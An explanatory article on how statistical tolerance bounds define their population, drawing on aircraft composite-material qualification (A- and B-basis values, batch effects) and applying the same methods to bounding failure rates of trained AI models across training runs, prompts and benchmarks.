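# What Counts as the Population in Statistical Bounds on Trained AI Models

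## How strength bounds for materials define their population

A statistical bound on a trained AI model is a claim such as "with 95% confidence, the model gives a harmful answer to fewer than one request in a thousand". The claim is based on tests of a limited number of cases but applies to a larger, mostly untested set, which statisticians call the population. For an AI model, it is not obvious what the population should contain. It could be the requests that users might send, the answers that the model might give to them, or all the models that the same developer could have trained on the same data. The bound can be very different for each.

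Aircraft engineers have answered a similar question for composite materials. A composite consists of strong fibres, often carbon, set in a plastic resin. A fabricator stacks thin sheets of fibre and resin, cures the stack under heat into a flat panel, and cuts the panel into small test pieces called specimens. Specimens that look identical break at different loads, but a wing designer needs a single strength figure. *Material Qualification and Equivalency for Polymer Matrix Composite Material Systems* (Tomblin, Ng and Raju, 2001) reproduces the United States airworthiness rule for this figure. If the load passes through a single member whose failure would make the component lose its structural integrity, the material must reach the design figure with 99% probability and 95% confidence. If other members would safely take over the load, 90% probability with 95% confidence is enough.

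### A-basis and B-basis values

Engineers call the stricter figure an A-basis value and the looser one a B-basis value. The standard method for calculating them comes from the Department of Defense's *Composite Materials Handbook* (MIL-HDBK-17-1F, 2002), since replaced by CMH-17. The handbook's chapter *Statistical Methods* defines an A-basis value as a 95% lower confidence bound on the first percentile of a population of measurements, and a B-basis value as the same bound on the tenth percentile. Both are tolerance bounds. With 95% confidence, at least 99% of the population meets or exceeds the A-basis value, and at least 90% meets or exceeds the B-basis value.

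The two percentages in each definition account for different sources of uncertainty. Suppose the tensile strength of a material follows a normal distribution with a mean of 1,000 megapascals (MPa) and a standard deviation of 125 MPa. One specimen in ten is then weaker than 840 MPa, and an engineer who knew the whole distribution would use 840 MPa as the B-basis value. The 90% accounts for this variation between specimens, which more testing cannot remove. In practice, the engineer has perhaps ten specimens and can only estimate the tenth percentile. The 95% accounts for the error in that estimate. The engineer uses a value low enough that, if the calculation were repeated on many samples of ten specimens, the result would fall below the true 840 MPa for 95% of the samples.

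For normally distributed strengths the formula is short:

$$B = \bar{x} - k_B\, s$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the specimens, $s$ is their standard deviation, and $k_B$ is a factor that depends on the number of specimens. The factor is 3.407 for five specimens, 1.974 for 18, and 1.282 with unlimited data. One example in MIL-HDBK-17-1F uses five strengths of 226, 227, 226, 232 and 252 ksi (thousands of pounds per square inch), which give a B-basis value of 195 ksi. Another five specimens of the same material could plausibly give 180 or 220, because a basis value is an estimate rather than a property of the material, and estimates from small samples vary widely.

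### Material that nobody has made yet

The 90% refers to a population of specimens that the formula does not define. MIL-HDBK-17-1F defines the population as all the measurements one might obtain in a given testing situation, such as every possible tensile strength measurement for a certain composite at room temperature and 95% humidity. If a manufacturer produced batches endlessly and tested specimens from each, the average strength would converge to a constant, the grand mean. If the manufacturer instead tested endless specimens from a single batch, the average would converge to a different constant, specific to that batch.

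Basis values apply to the endless series of batches. When the data come from several batches, the handbook's software computes a value that lies, with 95% confidence, below the chosen percentile of what the Department of Defense calls "a randomly chosen observation from a randomly chosen future batch". The population therefore includes material that does not yet exist when the tests are done.

Such a claim depends on the assumption that future batches will vary in the same way as the tested ones. Statisticians express this by treating the batch as a random effect, meaning that each batch shifts the strength up or down by a random amount. Test temperature is a fixed effect, since the engineer chooses it and its influence will be the same next year. Some factors can be treated as either random or fixed. According to MIL-HDBK-17-1F, differences between fabricators count as a random effect if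 the fabricators in the data are a small sample of all present and future ones. An engineer who only ever buys from the two firms tested doesn't need to consider that larger population. The choice therefore depends on what the engineer wants to claim and can't be made from the data alone.

The material specification also limits the population. In *Tenax®-E TPWF PEEK-HTA40 E13 3K 5HS Material Allowables Statistical Analysis Report*, Chavez-Salas (2023) reports test results for one carbon-fibre fabric on behalf of the National Center for Advanced Materials Performance (NCAMP) at Wichita State University. He warns aircraft companies to assume that the figures do not apply to material bought outside the named specification, which controls the raw materials, equipment and process. A parts maker that wants to use the figures has to show by testing that it can reproduce the original properties.

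Under an exception in the airworthiness rule, a designer may use a higher strength value than the rule otherwise permits if someone tests a specimen of each item before use and finds it strong enough. The designer then relies on knowledge of that item and much less on a bound for everything made to the specification.

### Batch, panel and specimen

Strength varies in layers. Edser (2026), in *Assessing the Robustness of Uncertainty Determination for In-Plane Property Datasets*, a report from the UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), describes three of them:

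- Batches differ because the fibre and the resin differ slightly each time a manufacturer makes them, and so does the way they bond.
- Panels from one batch differ because workers lay up the sheets less than perfectly consistently and because the time, temperature and pressure of the cure drift.
- Specimens from one panel differ because voids and fibres are unevenly spread through it, and because of the cutting and preparation of each piece.

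The statistical model in MIL-HDBK-17-1F writes each measurement as a sum:

$$x = \mu + b + e$$

where $\mu$ is the grand mean, $b$ the shift that all specimens of one batch share, and $e$ the scatter of the single specimen. The model has room for two sources of variation although composites typically have at least three. If all the data come from one set of test conditions, the differences between panels get mixed into the estimate of $b$, and the resulting basis value may be lower than it should be. Statisticians call sources that the data cannot separate confounded.

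A sound sampling plan spreads the specimens over every layer. Tomblin and colleagues take three batches, cure two panels from each in separate cycles, and cut three specimens from each panel, which makes 18. That is also the smallest sample from which CMH-17 allows a B-basis value. Edser lists the minimums, and Abumeri, Abdi and colleagues, in *Cost Effective Computational Approach for Generation of Polymeric Composite Material Allowables*, give the same figures:

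| Value | Sampling | Batches | Specimens |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-basis | Reduced | 3 | 18 |
| B-basis | Robust | 10 | 55 |
| A-basis | Reduced | 5 | 55 |
| A-basis | Robust | 10 | 75 |

Each count applies to one property under one set of test conditions, so a full programme breaks far more specimens than the table suggests. Tomblin and colleagues note that the added expense of robust sampling generally yields higher and more stable values. The counts are conventions and have changed over the years. In 2002 the Department of Defense required at least 30 specimens from at least five batches to publish a B-basis value, with distinct lots of fibre and resin for each of the first five batches. The robust plan of Tomblin and colleagues used five batches of 11. All of these plans call for several batches.

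Eighteen specimens from one batch could be put into the formula, but the answer would be wrong. They all share the same $b$, so their standard deviation leaves out the variation between batches. Suppose the grand mean is 560 MPa, with a standard deviation of 20 MPa between batches and 15 MPa within them, hence 25 MPa overall. The true tenth percentile of the population is then about 528 MPa. If the engineer happens to test a batch that is 20 MPa stronger than average, which is not unusual, the 18 specimens will have a mean near 580 MPa and a standard deviation near 15 MPa, and the formula will return roughly 550 MPa. Only about 65% of the population reaches that strength, although the engineer has promised 90%. Testing another hundred specimens from the same batch would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the strength of an atypical batch.

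If all specimens in a batch had the same strength, testing 18 of them would give no more information than testing one. MIL-HDBK-17-1F usually advises dividing a fixed number of specimens among as many batches as possible, but acknowledges that testing a new batch costs much more than testing several extra specimens from an old one.

Even three batches labelled as separate may not be independent draws. Chavez-Salas observes that manufacturers typically produce the material for a qualification programme within two or three weeks, and may take some ingredients for all the batches from the same production lot. The measured scatter is then smaller than the scatter over years of production. If it looks implausibly small, NCAMP usually raises it before calculating the bound. It continues to do so until roughly 8 to 15 production batches have supplied better evidence.

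### A B-basis value worked through

The NPL report of February 2026 contains a compact example. The manufacturer Hexcel supplied a carbon-fibre material in three batches. NPL cut the sheets in half, made two panels from each batch and cured every panel on its own, for six hours at 80 °C under vacuum. Its staff then pulled 18 specimens until they broke. The mean strength was 563.1 MPa and the standard deviation 23.9 MPa. With the factor for 18 specimens,

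$$B = 563.1 - 1.974 \times 23.9 = 515.9 \text{ MPa}$$

If the assumptions hold, then with 95% confidence at least 90% of the population has a strength of 515.9 MPa or more. If NPL had known the mean and standard deviation exactly, the factor would have been 1.282 and the value about 532.5 MPa. The bound is about 16.5 MPa lower because NPL had to estimate both from only 18 specimens.

The figure depends on using the normal distribution. Edser judged from the histograms that the Weibull distribution suited the data best, and that distribution gives 507.9 MPa. The Hanson–Koopmans method, which assumes much less about the shape of the distribution, gives 499.2 MPa. Changing the method can therefore move the bound as much as the whole allowance for the small sample does.

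All three calculations treat the 18 specimens as independent draws from one population. This is valid only if the three batches are similar enough that it does not matter which batch a specimen came from.

### Deciding whether batches may be pooled

Engineers check this with the k-sample Anderson–Darling test, where k is the number of batches. The test assumes no particular distribution. Its starting hypothesis is that all the batches come from identical populations. If so, the share of specimens below any given strength should be about the same in every batch as in the combined data.

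To carry out the test, the analyst puts all $n$ measurements in order and goes through the distinct values one by one. At the $j$-th value the analyst counts how many specimens of batch $i$ lie below it ($F_{ij}$) and how many of the combined sample do ($H_j$), with a specimen exactly at the value counting as half. With $n_i$ specimens in batch $i$ and $h_j$ specimens exactly at the $j$-th value, the statistic is

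$$ADK = \frac{n-1}{n^2(k-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{1}{n_i} \sum_{j} h_j\, \frac{(nF_{ij} - n_iH_j)^2}{H_j(n-H_j) - nh_j/4}$$

The squared term is zero when batch $i$ has exactly its proportional share of specimens below the value, and it grows as the batch departs from that share. The denominator is small near the weakest and strongest values, so differences in the tails count for more, which is useful because a basis value describes the weak tail.

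If the batches are alike, the statistic averages about 1. The threshold depends on the number and size of the batches, and the handbook's formula gives about 1.92 for three batches of six specimens. If the result is above the threshold, the analyst can conclude, at a 5% risk of error, that the batches come from different populations. If it is below, the analyst can pool the batches and fit a normal or other distribution to the combined data.

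However, passing the test is weak evidence that the batches are alike. With six specimens per batch, the test can easily miss a moderate difference between batches, and MIL-HDBK-17-1F warns that pooling unlike batches can produce values that are too optimistic.

The published accounts conflict on what to do after a failed test. Edser remarks in passing that engineers use non-parametric methods, which assume no particular distribution, when batches differ. But he also lists Hanson–Koopmans, a non-parametric method, among those that require poolable data. Chavez-Salas states that non-parametric methods need batches similar enough to group together, and the Department of Defense flowchart likewise assigns data with batch differences to other methods. Chavez-Salas's account is sounder, because dropping the assumption of a normal distribution does not account for specimens sharing a batch.

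When the batches can't be treated as one population, NCAMP uses a random-effects analysis of variance (ANOVA), which separates the scatter between batches from the scatter within them and accounts for the small number of batches. This can lower the bound considerably. In one of the Wichita tests, engineers compressed specimens of a laminate at 180 °F after exposing them to moisture. The mean strength was 53.38 ksi, and with three batches the ANOVA gave a bound of 36.81 ksi, only 69% of the mean. Treating 18 specimens with the same overall scatter as one population would have given a bound near 45 ksi.

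NCAMP does not recommend using the lower figure either. The method can be extremely conservative with fewer than five batches, so Chavez-Salas labels such results "estimates" and leaves them out of the recommended values. With only one or two batches, NCAMP can use a borrowed figure for the scatter, which the organisation behind CMH-17 has not approved.

### What could play the part of the batch in AI

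Training an AI model also has a specification, a production process and a product that somebody tests. The behaviour of a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights step by step until the model predicts its training data well, and usually adjusts them further to make the model's answers more helpful or safer.

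The training recipe is the data, code, architecture (the layout of the network) and settings that a developer uses to train a model. A training run is one complete execution of the recipe, and it produces one set of weights. Some parts of a run are deliberately random, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. A number called the seed fixes this randomness, so repeating the recipe with a new seed gives different weights. The developer saves the weights from time to time during a run, and each saved set is a checkpoint. The released model is the one fixed set of weights that users receive.

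Users send the model prompts, which are questions or instructions. Most chatbots generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a different response each time. A sampled answer is one response drawn from all those the model could give.

A training recipe resembles a material specification fairly closely, since both set out how to make a product without fixing every detail of it. The counterpart of the batch is harder to identify because results can be grouped at several levels. Sampled answers to one prompt share that prompt, much as specimens share a panel. All the prompts in a test go to the same model, the checkpoints of a run share its history, and the runs of a recipe share the recipe. If a tester sends 500 prompts to a released model and collects 20 answers to each, the 10,000 results might count as 10,000 independent observations, as 500 (one per prompt), or as one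 (for the model), depending on which grouping is treated as the batch.

One major limitation of the comparison with materials is that a developer makes the released model once and copies it exactly, so every user receives the same weights. A fabricator, by contrast, makes each aircraft part separately, often from a batch that did not exist when the engineers ran their tests, and no two parts are quite the same.

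## Calculating a bound when variation comes in layers

A bound on a training recipe has to account for other training runs, while a bound on one released model can ignore them. Before training the next version, a developer might want to state how often models made by the recipe give harmful answers. That claim would have to cover the next model, whose weights nobody has tested.

In an invented example, a developer trains five models from one recipe, changing only the seed. The developer tests each model on a separate random sample of 2,000 prompts from one prompt distribution (the kinds of input the claim covers and how often each occurs). The models fail on 20, 28, 16, 52 and 24 prompts, or 1.0, 1.4, 0.8, 2.6 and 1.2%. In total, there are 140 failures in 10,000 results, an average of 1.4%.

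The quickest calculation treats all 10,000 results as independent. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error in the average, is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.014 \times 0.986}{10{,}000}} = 0.12 \text{ percentage points}$$

A normally distributed quantity stays below its mean plus 1.645 standard deviations 95% of the time, so the 95% upper bound is 1.4 + 1.645 × 0.12, or about 1.6%.

However, the results are not independent. If all five models had the same underlying failure rate of 1.4%, random prompt selection would give their measured rates a standard deviation of about 0.26 percentage points. The actual standard deviation is 0.71 points. Run 4 failed 52 times when 28 failures would have been typical, and that gap is far too large to attribute to prompt selection. The models themselves differ, and using 1.6% as a bound on the recipe ignores that variation.

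### Variance between runs and within them

The model that MIL-HDBK-17-1F uses for batches and specimens also fits runs and prompts. Let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if run $i$ fails on its $j$-th prompt and 0 if it passes. Then

$$y_{ij} = \mu + b_i + e_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the average failure rate over all the runs the recipe could produce, $b_i$ is the amount by which run $i$'s true rate differs from that average, and $e_{ij}$ is the remaining variation from prompt to prompt. The variance of $b$ is the between-run variance, $\sigma_b^2$. The variance of $e$ is the within-run variance, $\sigma_w^2$. If the models generate text partly at random, $e$ also contains the variation among repeated answers to one prompt.

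Both variances can be estimated from the five runs. For a pass/fail result with failure rate $p$, the within-run variance $\sigma_w^2$ is $p(1-p)$. Averaged over the five runs, this is 0.0138, or 138 squared percentage points. The measured failure rates have a variance of 0.50 squared points, but part of that comes from chance in the sampling of prompts. That part is $\sigma_w^2/m$, where $m$ is the number of prompts per run, which is 138/2,000, or 0.07. Subtracting it leaves 0.43 as the estimate of the between-run variance $\sigma_b^2$. The square root, 0.66 points, is the estimated standard deviation of the true failure rates.

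The intraclass correlation $\rho$ expresses the between-run variance as a share of the total:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2} = \frac{0.43}{0.43 + 138} \approx 0.003$$

It is also the correlation between any two results from the same run. A value of 0.003 is negligible for a single answer, because knowing which model gave the answer hardly helps to predict whether it failed. It matters when someone averages 2,000 answers from the same model. The prompt-to-prompt variation mostly cancels in the average, but the run's own shift $b_i$ is in every result and doesn't cancel.

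### What 10,000 results are worth

With $k$ runs of $m$ prompts each, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{km}$$

If the results were independent, it would be $(\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2)/km$. Dividing the true variance by this one gives the design effect:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, traces the formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. The materials handbook uses the same formula to decide how many specimens to test. It suggests assuming a $\rho$ of one half, which gives a design effect of 3.5 for six specimens per batch. In the five-run example, $\rho$ is more than a hundred times smaller, but the design effect is larger, at 1 + 1,999 × 0.0031, or about 7.2, because each run supplies 2,000 results.

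The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the correlated ones. Here it is 10,000 divided by 7.2, or roughly 1,400. The standard error of the average rises from 0.12 to 0.32 points.

More prompts would barely help, because as $m$ grows, the effective sample size of a single run approaches a ceiling of $1/\rho$, about 320 in this example. Five runs can therefore never be equivalent to more than about 1,600 independent results. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports the same ceiling one layer down, for repeated ratings of a single item. On one benchmark, it found that a language model's ten ratings of an item were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

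The variance formula also shows that adding training runs can reduce the standard error more than adding prompts. If the developer tested the same five models on 100,000 prompts each, fifty times as many, the standard error would fall only from 0.32 to 0.29 points. Dividing the original 10,000 prompts among 50 runs would cut it to 0.15 points, but 45 extra training runs usually cost far more than extra prompts.

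These figures are uncertain because the estimate of $\rho$ rests on five runs. If the true failure rates follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval for $\rho$ runs from about 0.0008 to 0.029, which corresponds to an effective sample size between about 170 and 3,800. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) gives an example of a variance estimate that changed greatly with more data. It tests five language models under conditions set by shared random seeds, none of them training seeds. The component shared by results from the same seed seemed to account for 2% of the variance with three seeds, but 69% with nine. With nine seeds, the design effect was 3.75, so 45 results carried as much information as 12 independent ones.

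### A bound on the average over runs

The simplest correct way to bound the recipe's average failure rate is to reduce each run to its measured rate and treat the five rates as the observations. This makes the run the unit of inference, the item that counts as one independent observation. The five rates have a mean of 1.4% and a standard deviation $s$ of 0.707 percentage points, so the standard error is 0.707/√5, or 0.32 points. This agrees with the figure from the design effect.

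The multiplier has to change as well. The value 1.645 is correct if the standard deviation is known, but here it comes from five numbers. The t distribution allows for that, and with four degrees of freedom (the number of runs minus one) its 95% point is 2.132. The bound is

$$1.4 + 2.132 \times 0.316 \approx 2.1\%$$

An analyst who corrected the sample size to 1,400 but kept the multiplier 1.645 would get 1.9%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) reports the same problem in simulations of text classifiers tested on several texts per person. Intervals were accurate only after adjusting both the effective sample size and the degrees of freedom.

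Standard software for grouped data doesn't necessarily solve this. Didenko and colleagues cite a common rule that the usual corrections for clustering need about 50 groups. They note that with 11 to 20 groups, tests with a nominal 5% error rate produce false alarms 8 to 12% of the time, and few developers will train even 11 copies of a large model.

### Fixed and random factors

The 2.1% bound treats the run as a random factor, so the five models represent all the others the recipe could have produced. If the developer only wants to describe particular models, the run becomes a fixed factor. The population then excludes other possible runs, so $\sigma_b^2$ drops out of the calculation.

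Suppose the developer releases run 3, which failed on 16 of its 2,000 prompts, and makes a claim about that model alone. The only uncertainty then comes from the choice of prompts. The standard error is 0.20 points, and the approximate 95% upper bound is 0.8 + 1.645 × 0.20, or 1.1%. This bound is sound for users of run 3, even though it is lower than the five models' average failure rate, but it would be a poor bound for the next model from the same recipe.

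(Choosing run 3 because it scored best adds a complication. A model with the lowest measured rate has probably been somewhat lucky with its prompts, so the developer should test it again on new ones.)

If the five models are the whole population, for example because a company runs all five and sends each a fifth of its traffic, 1.6% is about the right upper bound on their average failure rate, but it isn't a valid bound for the recipe.

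Prompts can also be treated as a fixed factor. If a claim covers only the 2,000 questions in a certain benchmark, and the model always gives the same answer to each, the measured failure rate is the true rate and needs no allowance for sampling. Most safety claims concern prompts that users have yet to write, so their bounds have to treat prompts as a random factor.

In the example every run had its own prompts. Evaluators more often give all the models the same set, which makes prompts and runs crossed factors, and the variance of the average gains a term:

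$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_p^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{km}$$

Here $\sigma_p^2$ is the variance in difficulty among prompts, and $\sigma_r^2$ is the remaining variance, including that from prompts that are hard for one run and easy for another. An unusually hard set of prompts raises every run's failure rate, and training more runs does not correct this. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) uses a model of this kind for two agent designs, each trained on the same 30 seeds and tested on maps of a simulated grid world. The term for map difficulty applies only to claims about new maps, and it cancels when the two designs are compared on the same maps.

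All the runs in the five-run example learned from the same data, so the training data is a fixed factor. A harmful habit that every model learns from that data raises the mean but adds nothing to the scatter. No bound from these runs, including the 2.1%, covers models that the developer trains on new data.

### Bounding a mean or a percentile

Most AI evaluations report a mean with an error margin, whereas A-basis and B-basis values are bounds on a percentile.

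A percentile over single answers is of little use for pass/fail results. If a model fails on 1.4% of prompts, the 90th percentile of its results is a pass. A percentile is useful when each item has a graded score, such as a specimen's breaking strength or a training run's failure rate. The developer can therefore ask for a failure rate that at least 90% of the recipe's runs stay below.

The calculation is the one for a B-basis value with the sign reversed, because high failure rates are the bad ones. The factor for five observations is 3.407, so

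$$1.4 + 3.407 \times 0.707 \approx 3.8\%$$

With 95% confidence, at least 90% of runs stay at or below 3.8%. The bound on the mean was 2.1%. Run 4 exceeds it at 2.6%, which is consistent with the bound because individual runs can be much worse than the average. But a developer who will train one more model and release it however it turns out learns little from the average, because the model's users get a single draw from the distribution.

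The two kinds of bound also respond differently to more data. The table shows the 95% confidence bounds for different numbers of runs, assuming the mean stays at 1.4% and the standard deviation at 0.707 points. *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 1* tabulates such tolerance factors for the normal distribution.

| Runs | Bound on the mean | Factor for 90% of runs | Bound for 90% of runs | Factor for 99% of runs | Bound for 99% of runs |
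|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6% | 6.158 | 5.8% | 10.552 | 8.9% |
| 5 | 2.1% | 3.407 | 3.8% | 5.741 | 5.5% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 2.355 | 3.1% | 3.981 | 4.2% |
| 18 | 1.7% | 1.974 | 2.8% | 3.370 | 3.8% |
| Unlimited | 1.4% | 1.282 | 2.3% | 2.326 | 3.0% |

With unlimited runs, the bound on the mean would shrink to the mean itself, but the bound for 90% of runs would stop at 2.3%, because one run in ten is worse than that. With only three runs, the bound for 90% of runs sits above the mean by nearly five times as much as it would if the distribution were known. Adding two more runs lowers it by almost two percentage points, while going from 10 runs to 18 lowers it by only 0.3.

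### Where the normal approximation is weak

The bound for run 3 is based on 16 failures and uses the Wald method, which places the same margin on both sides of the measured rate. When failures are rare, the uncertainty is larger above the measured rate than below it. The Wilson method corrects for this and gives 1.20% instead of 1.13%. The Clopper–Pearson method, which uses the exact binomial distribution, gives 1.21%. Anglin found the Wald method among the least accurate, with coverage sometimes far below the intended 95%. It fails completely when a model passes every test, because the bound is then zero. The exact 95% bound for no failures in 2,000 prompts is 0.15%.

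This error is smaller than the error in the 3.8% figure, which assumes that failure rates are normally distributed across runs. There is reason to doubt that assumption. A normal distribution with mean 1.4% and standard deviation 0.707% would give about one run in forty a negative failure rate. The measured rates are also lopsided, with four between 0.8% and 1.4% and one at 2.6%.

A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the rates are normal, rules out negative rates and allows a longer upper tail. Applying the same factor to the logarithms of the five rates and converting back gives a bound of 5.9%. Five runs are too few to tell which distribution is right. MIL-HDBK-17-1F states that there is no useful test of whether batch means are normal with fewer than twenty batches. A developer with five runs should probably report both bounds and treat 3.8% as the optimistic one.

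Another option is to assume no distribution at all and use the worst run as the bound. The National Research Council's *Testing of Body Armor Materials* (2012) gives the smallest sample for which this works:

$$n = \frac{\log \alpha}{\log p}$$

where $p$ is the share of the population to cover and $1-\alpha$ is the confidence. Covering 90% of runs with 95% confidence takes 29 runs, and covering 99% takes 299. With five runs, the confidence that at least 90% of runs are no worse than the worst one tested is only $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%.

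Treating each measured rate as the run's true rate is also somewhat imprecise. About 14% of the variance among the five measured rates comes from the prompts, so true rates vary slightly less than measured ones. Strictly, the 3.8% is a bound on the rates that future runs would show in tests of 2,000 prompts.

### Tolerance limits that use both layers

Statisticians have developed methods that model between-group and within-group variation separately instead of reducing each group to its mean. Krishnamoorthy and Mathew (2004) review these methods and add their own in *One-Sided Tolerance Limits in Balanced and Unbalanced One-Way Random Models*. Standard theory would give a tolerance limit if the ratio of between-group to within-group variance were known, but in practice all the methods have to get information about that ratio from the same small sample.

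In 1983, Mee and Owen derived the limit as though the ratio were known, then replaced the ratio with a confidence limit for it. This guards against underestimating how much the groups differ.

Mark Vangel published a further method in 1992, with composite materials as its application. The formula that Chavez-Salas gives for batches that can't be pooled works in the same way, and its structure is easy to follow. The analyst looks up two tolerance factors. One, $k_0$, is for the total number of specimens and would be right if batches did not differ. The other, $k_1$, is for the number of batches and would be right if all the variation lay between them. The formula then moves between the two:

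$$T = \frac{k_0 - k_1/\sqrt{m} + (k_1 - k_0)\sqrt{u/(u+m-1)}}{1 - 1/\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of specimens per batch, and $u$ is $m$ times the variance of the batch means, divided by the variance within batches. If $u$ is 1, the batches differ no more than they would by chance, and $T$ equals $k_0$. As $u$ grows, $T$ approaches $k_1$.

One of Vangel's examples has five batches of five specimens, with a mean tensile strength of 388.4. Treating the 25 specimens as independent would give a B-basis value of about 360. The formula gives 338.0, matching the figure Krishnamoorthy and Mathew report for one of Vangel's two approximations. Their own simulation-based method gives 337.7.

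These limits cover a single specimen from a future batch, which is what an aircraft designer needs. Krishnamoorthy and Mathew also solve a problem that is closer to the one for AI models, which is to bound the true value of a group, free of measurement error. Their example uses two sulphur measurements on each of four bottles of coal to bound the true sulphur content of nearly all such bottles, much as a developer would bound the true failure rate of nearly all runs.

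Their method draws many sets of values for the mean and the two variances that are plausible given the data. For each set, it calculates the 90th percentile of the true group values, and the bound is the 95th percentile of those results. They also derive a shortcut formula, which lowers the 3.8% for the five runs by only about 0.02 percentage points, so removing the noise from the prompts makes almost no difference when each run has 2,000 of them. In their simulations, which used normally distributed data, the achieved confidence was between 93% and 100% for 3 to 35 groups.

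The methods for single specimens need more care outside materials testing. AI evaluations tend to have few runs, thousands of results per run and a tiny $\rho$, and some of the approximations become inaccurate under those conditions. For three groups of 1,000 results with no correlation, Krishnamoorthy and Mathew found that the simpler of Vangel's two approximations put the limit on average 5.4 standard deviations above the mean, when the true percentile was only 1.28 above it. His other approximation set the limit too low and achieved 78% confidence instead of 95%.

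### Why one run is not enough

With two runs, the tolerance factor for 90% of the population is about 20.6. If the developer had trained only runs 1 and 2, which failed on 1.0% and 1.4% of prompts, the bound for 90% of runs would be 7.0%. With one run, this kind of bound cannot be calculated, because the estimate of between-run variance is a sum of squares divided by the number of runs minus one, and both are zero.

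A different formula would not fix this problem. Suppose the developer trains only run 3 and tests it on a million prompts. The measured failure rate will be very close to $\mu + b_3$, the true rate of that model. Say it is 0.8%. The recipe's average might also be 0.8%, with every run behaving almost identically, or it might be 3%, with run 3 a lucky exception. Both explanations predict the same results on every prompt because $\mu$ and $b_3$ enter the data only as a sum, so testing more prompts cannot distinguish between them.

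Dividing the prompts into groups doesn't help either. A tester could split 2,000 prompts into five sets of 400 and calculate a failure rate for each. The five rates would differ, but only because of the choice of prompts, since all five sets went to the same model and share the same $b_3$. Resampling the results by computer has the same limitation. Ecologists call it pseudoreplication to treat repeated measurements of one experimental unit as if they came from several.

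*The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026) separates the two sources of variation in a single run's score. The variation from randomly sampled answers shrinks as the model answers each problem more times. More evaluation does not reduce the variation from training, which had a standard deviation of 0.0053 in one setting. Measuring that figure required repeating the training with different seeds.

Some researchers try to estimate run-to-run noise without repeat runs. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) compares 16 configurations of small language models. With one seed per configuration, its statistical model had as many coefficients as observations, so no data were left to estimate the noise. The study first assumed that most of the changes between configurations have no effect, and treated the typical size of the apparent effects as noise. This gave a standard error of 0.0102 nats (a unit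 of prediction error) for an effect. Repeat runs later gave a standard deviation of 0.0036 nats for a single run. If the errors of different runs are independent, that implies a standard error of about 0.0018 nats for an effect measured with one seed per configuration. Only the repeats showed that the first estimate was more than five times too large.

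## Prompts and repeated answers within one trained model

A claim about the released model alone avoids the problem of having only one training run. A tester can send that model as many prompts as the budget allows. Two sources of variation remain, because the tester tries only some of the prompts users might send and sees only some of the answers the model might give to each.

### Test questions as a sample

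Developers usually test language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. A score of 80% is an exact count of the model's correct answers on those questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) proposes treating the questions as random draws from an infinite population of unseen questions, so the score needs an error margin as an estimate of how the model would do on that population. For example, someone who tests a model on 2,500 arithmetic problems usually wants to know how well it does arithmetic in general, and those problems are only a sample of the ones they could have used.

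The score on question $i$ then has two parts:

$$s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$$

where $x_i$ is the average score the model would get if it answered the question endlessly, and $\epsilon_i$ is the luck of the particular answer. With $n$ independent questions, the standard error of the benchmark score is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by $\sqrt{n}$.

In many benchmarks the questions are not independent. DROP, a test of reading comprehension, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages of text. A model that misreads a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong, so the passage plays the part of the batch. Miller corrects for this by adding a term to the squared standard error:

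$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2 = SE^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{pairs}} d_i\, d_j$$

For every pair of questions $i$ and $j$ about the same passage, the analyst multiplies $d_i$ by $d_j$, the amounts by which the two scores differ from the average score. The product is positive if both scores are above average or both are below. If the model tends to do well or badly on a passage's questions together, the positive products add up and the standard error grows. If its scores on those questions are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

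Miller applied the correction to results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, it roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the 9,622 questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which contains the same 250 maths problems in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled. On RACE-H, also a reading test but with only three or four questions per passage, it rose by a tenth.

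The correction works only for groups that somebody has labelled. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and found that answers to some questions remained correlated even after accounting for differences in the models' abilities. A benchmark can therefore contain unlabelled clusters, so even the corrected standard error may be too small.

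### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Some claims do not need Miller's larger population. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, as AI 800-3. The report defines two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on one fixed set of questions, so the questions are a fixed factor. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set, which makes the questions a random factor.

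The best estimates of benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy may be the same number, but their uncertainties differ. Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). NIST's *New Report*, a web page that summarises the work, compares the confidence intervals for GPQA-Diamond. The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they include uncertainty from the choice of questions, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer could then say that one model did better on these questions, but not that it would do better on a new set of the same kind.

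An interval based on the usual standard error, the standard deviation of the question scores divided by $\sqrt{n}$, is valid for generalized accuracy. It is too wide for benchmark accuracy because it includes variation from sampling questions, while benchmark accuracy concerns a fixed set of questions.

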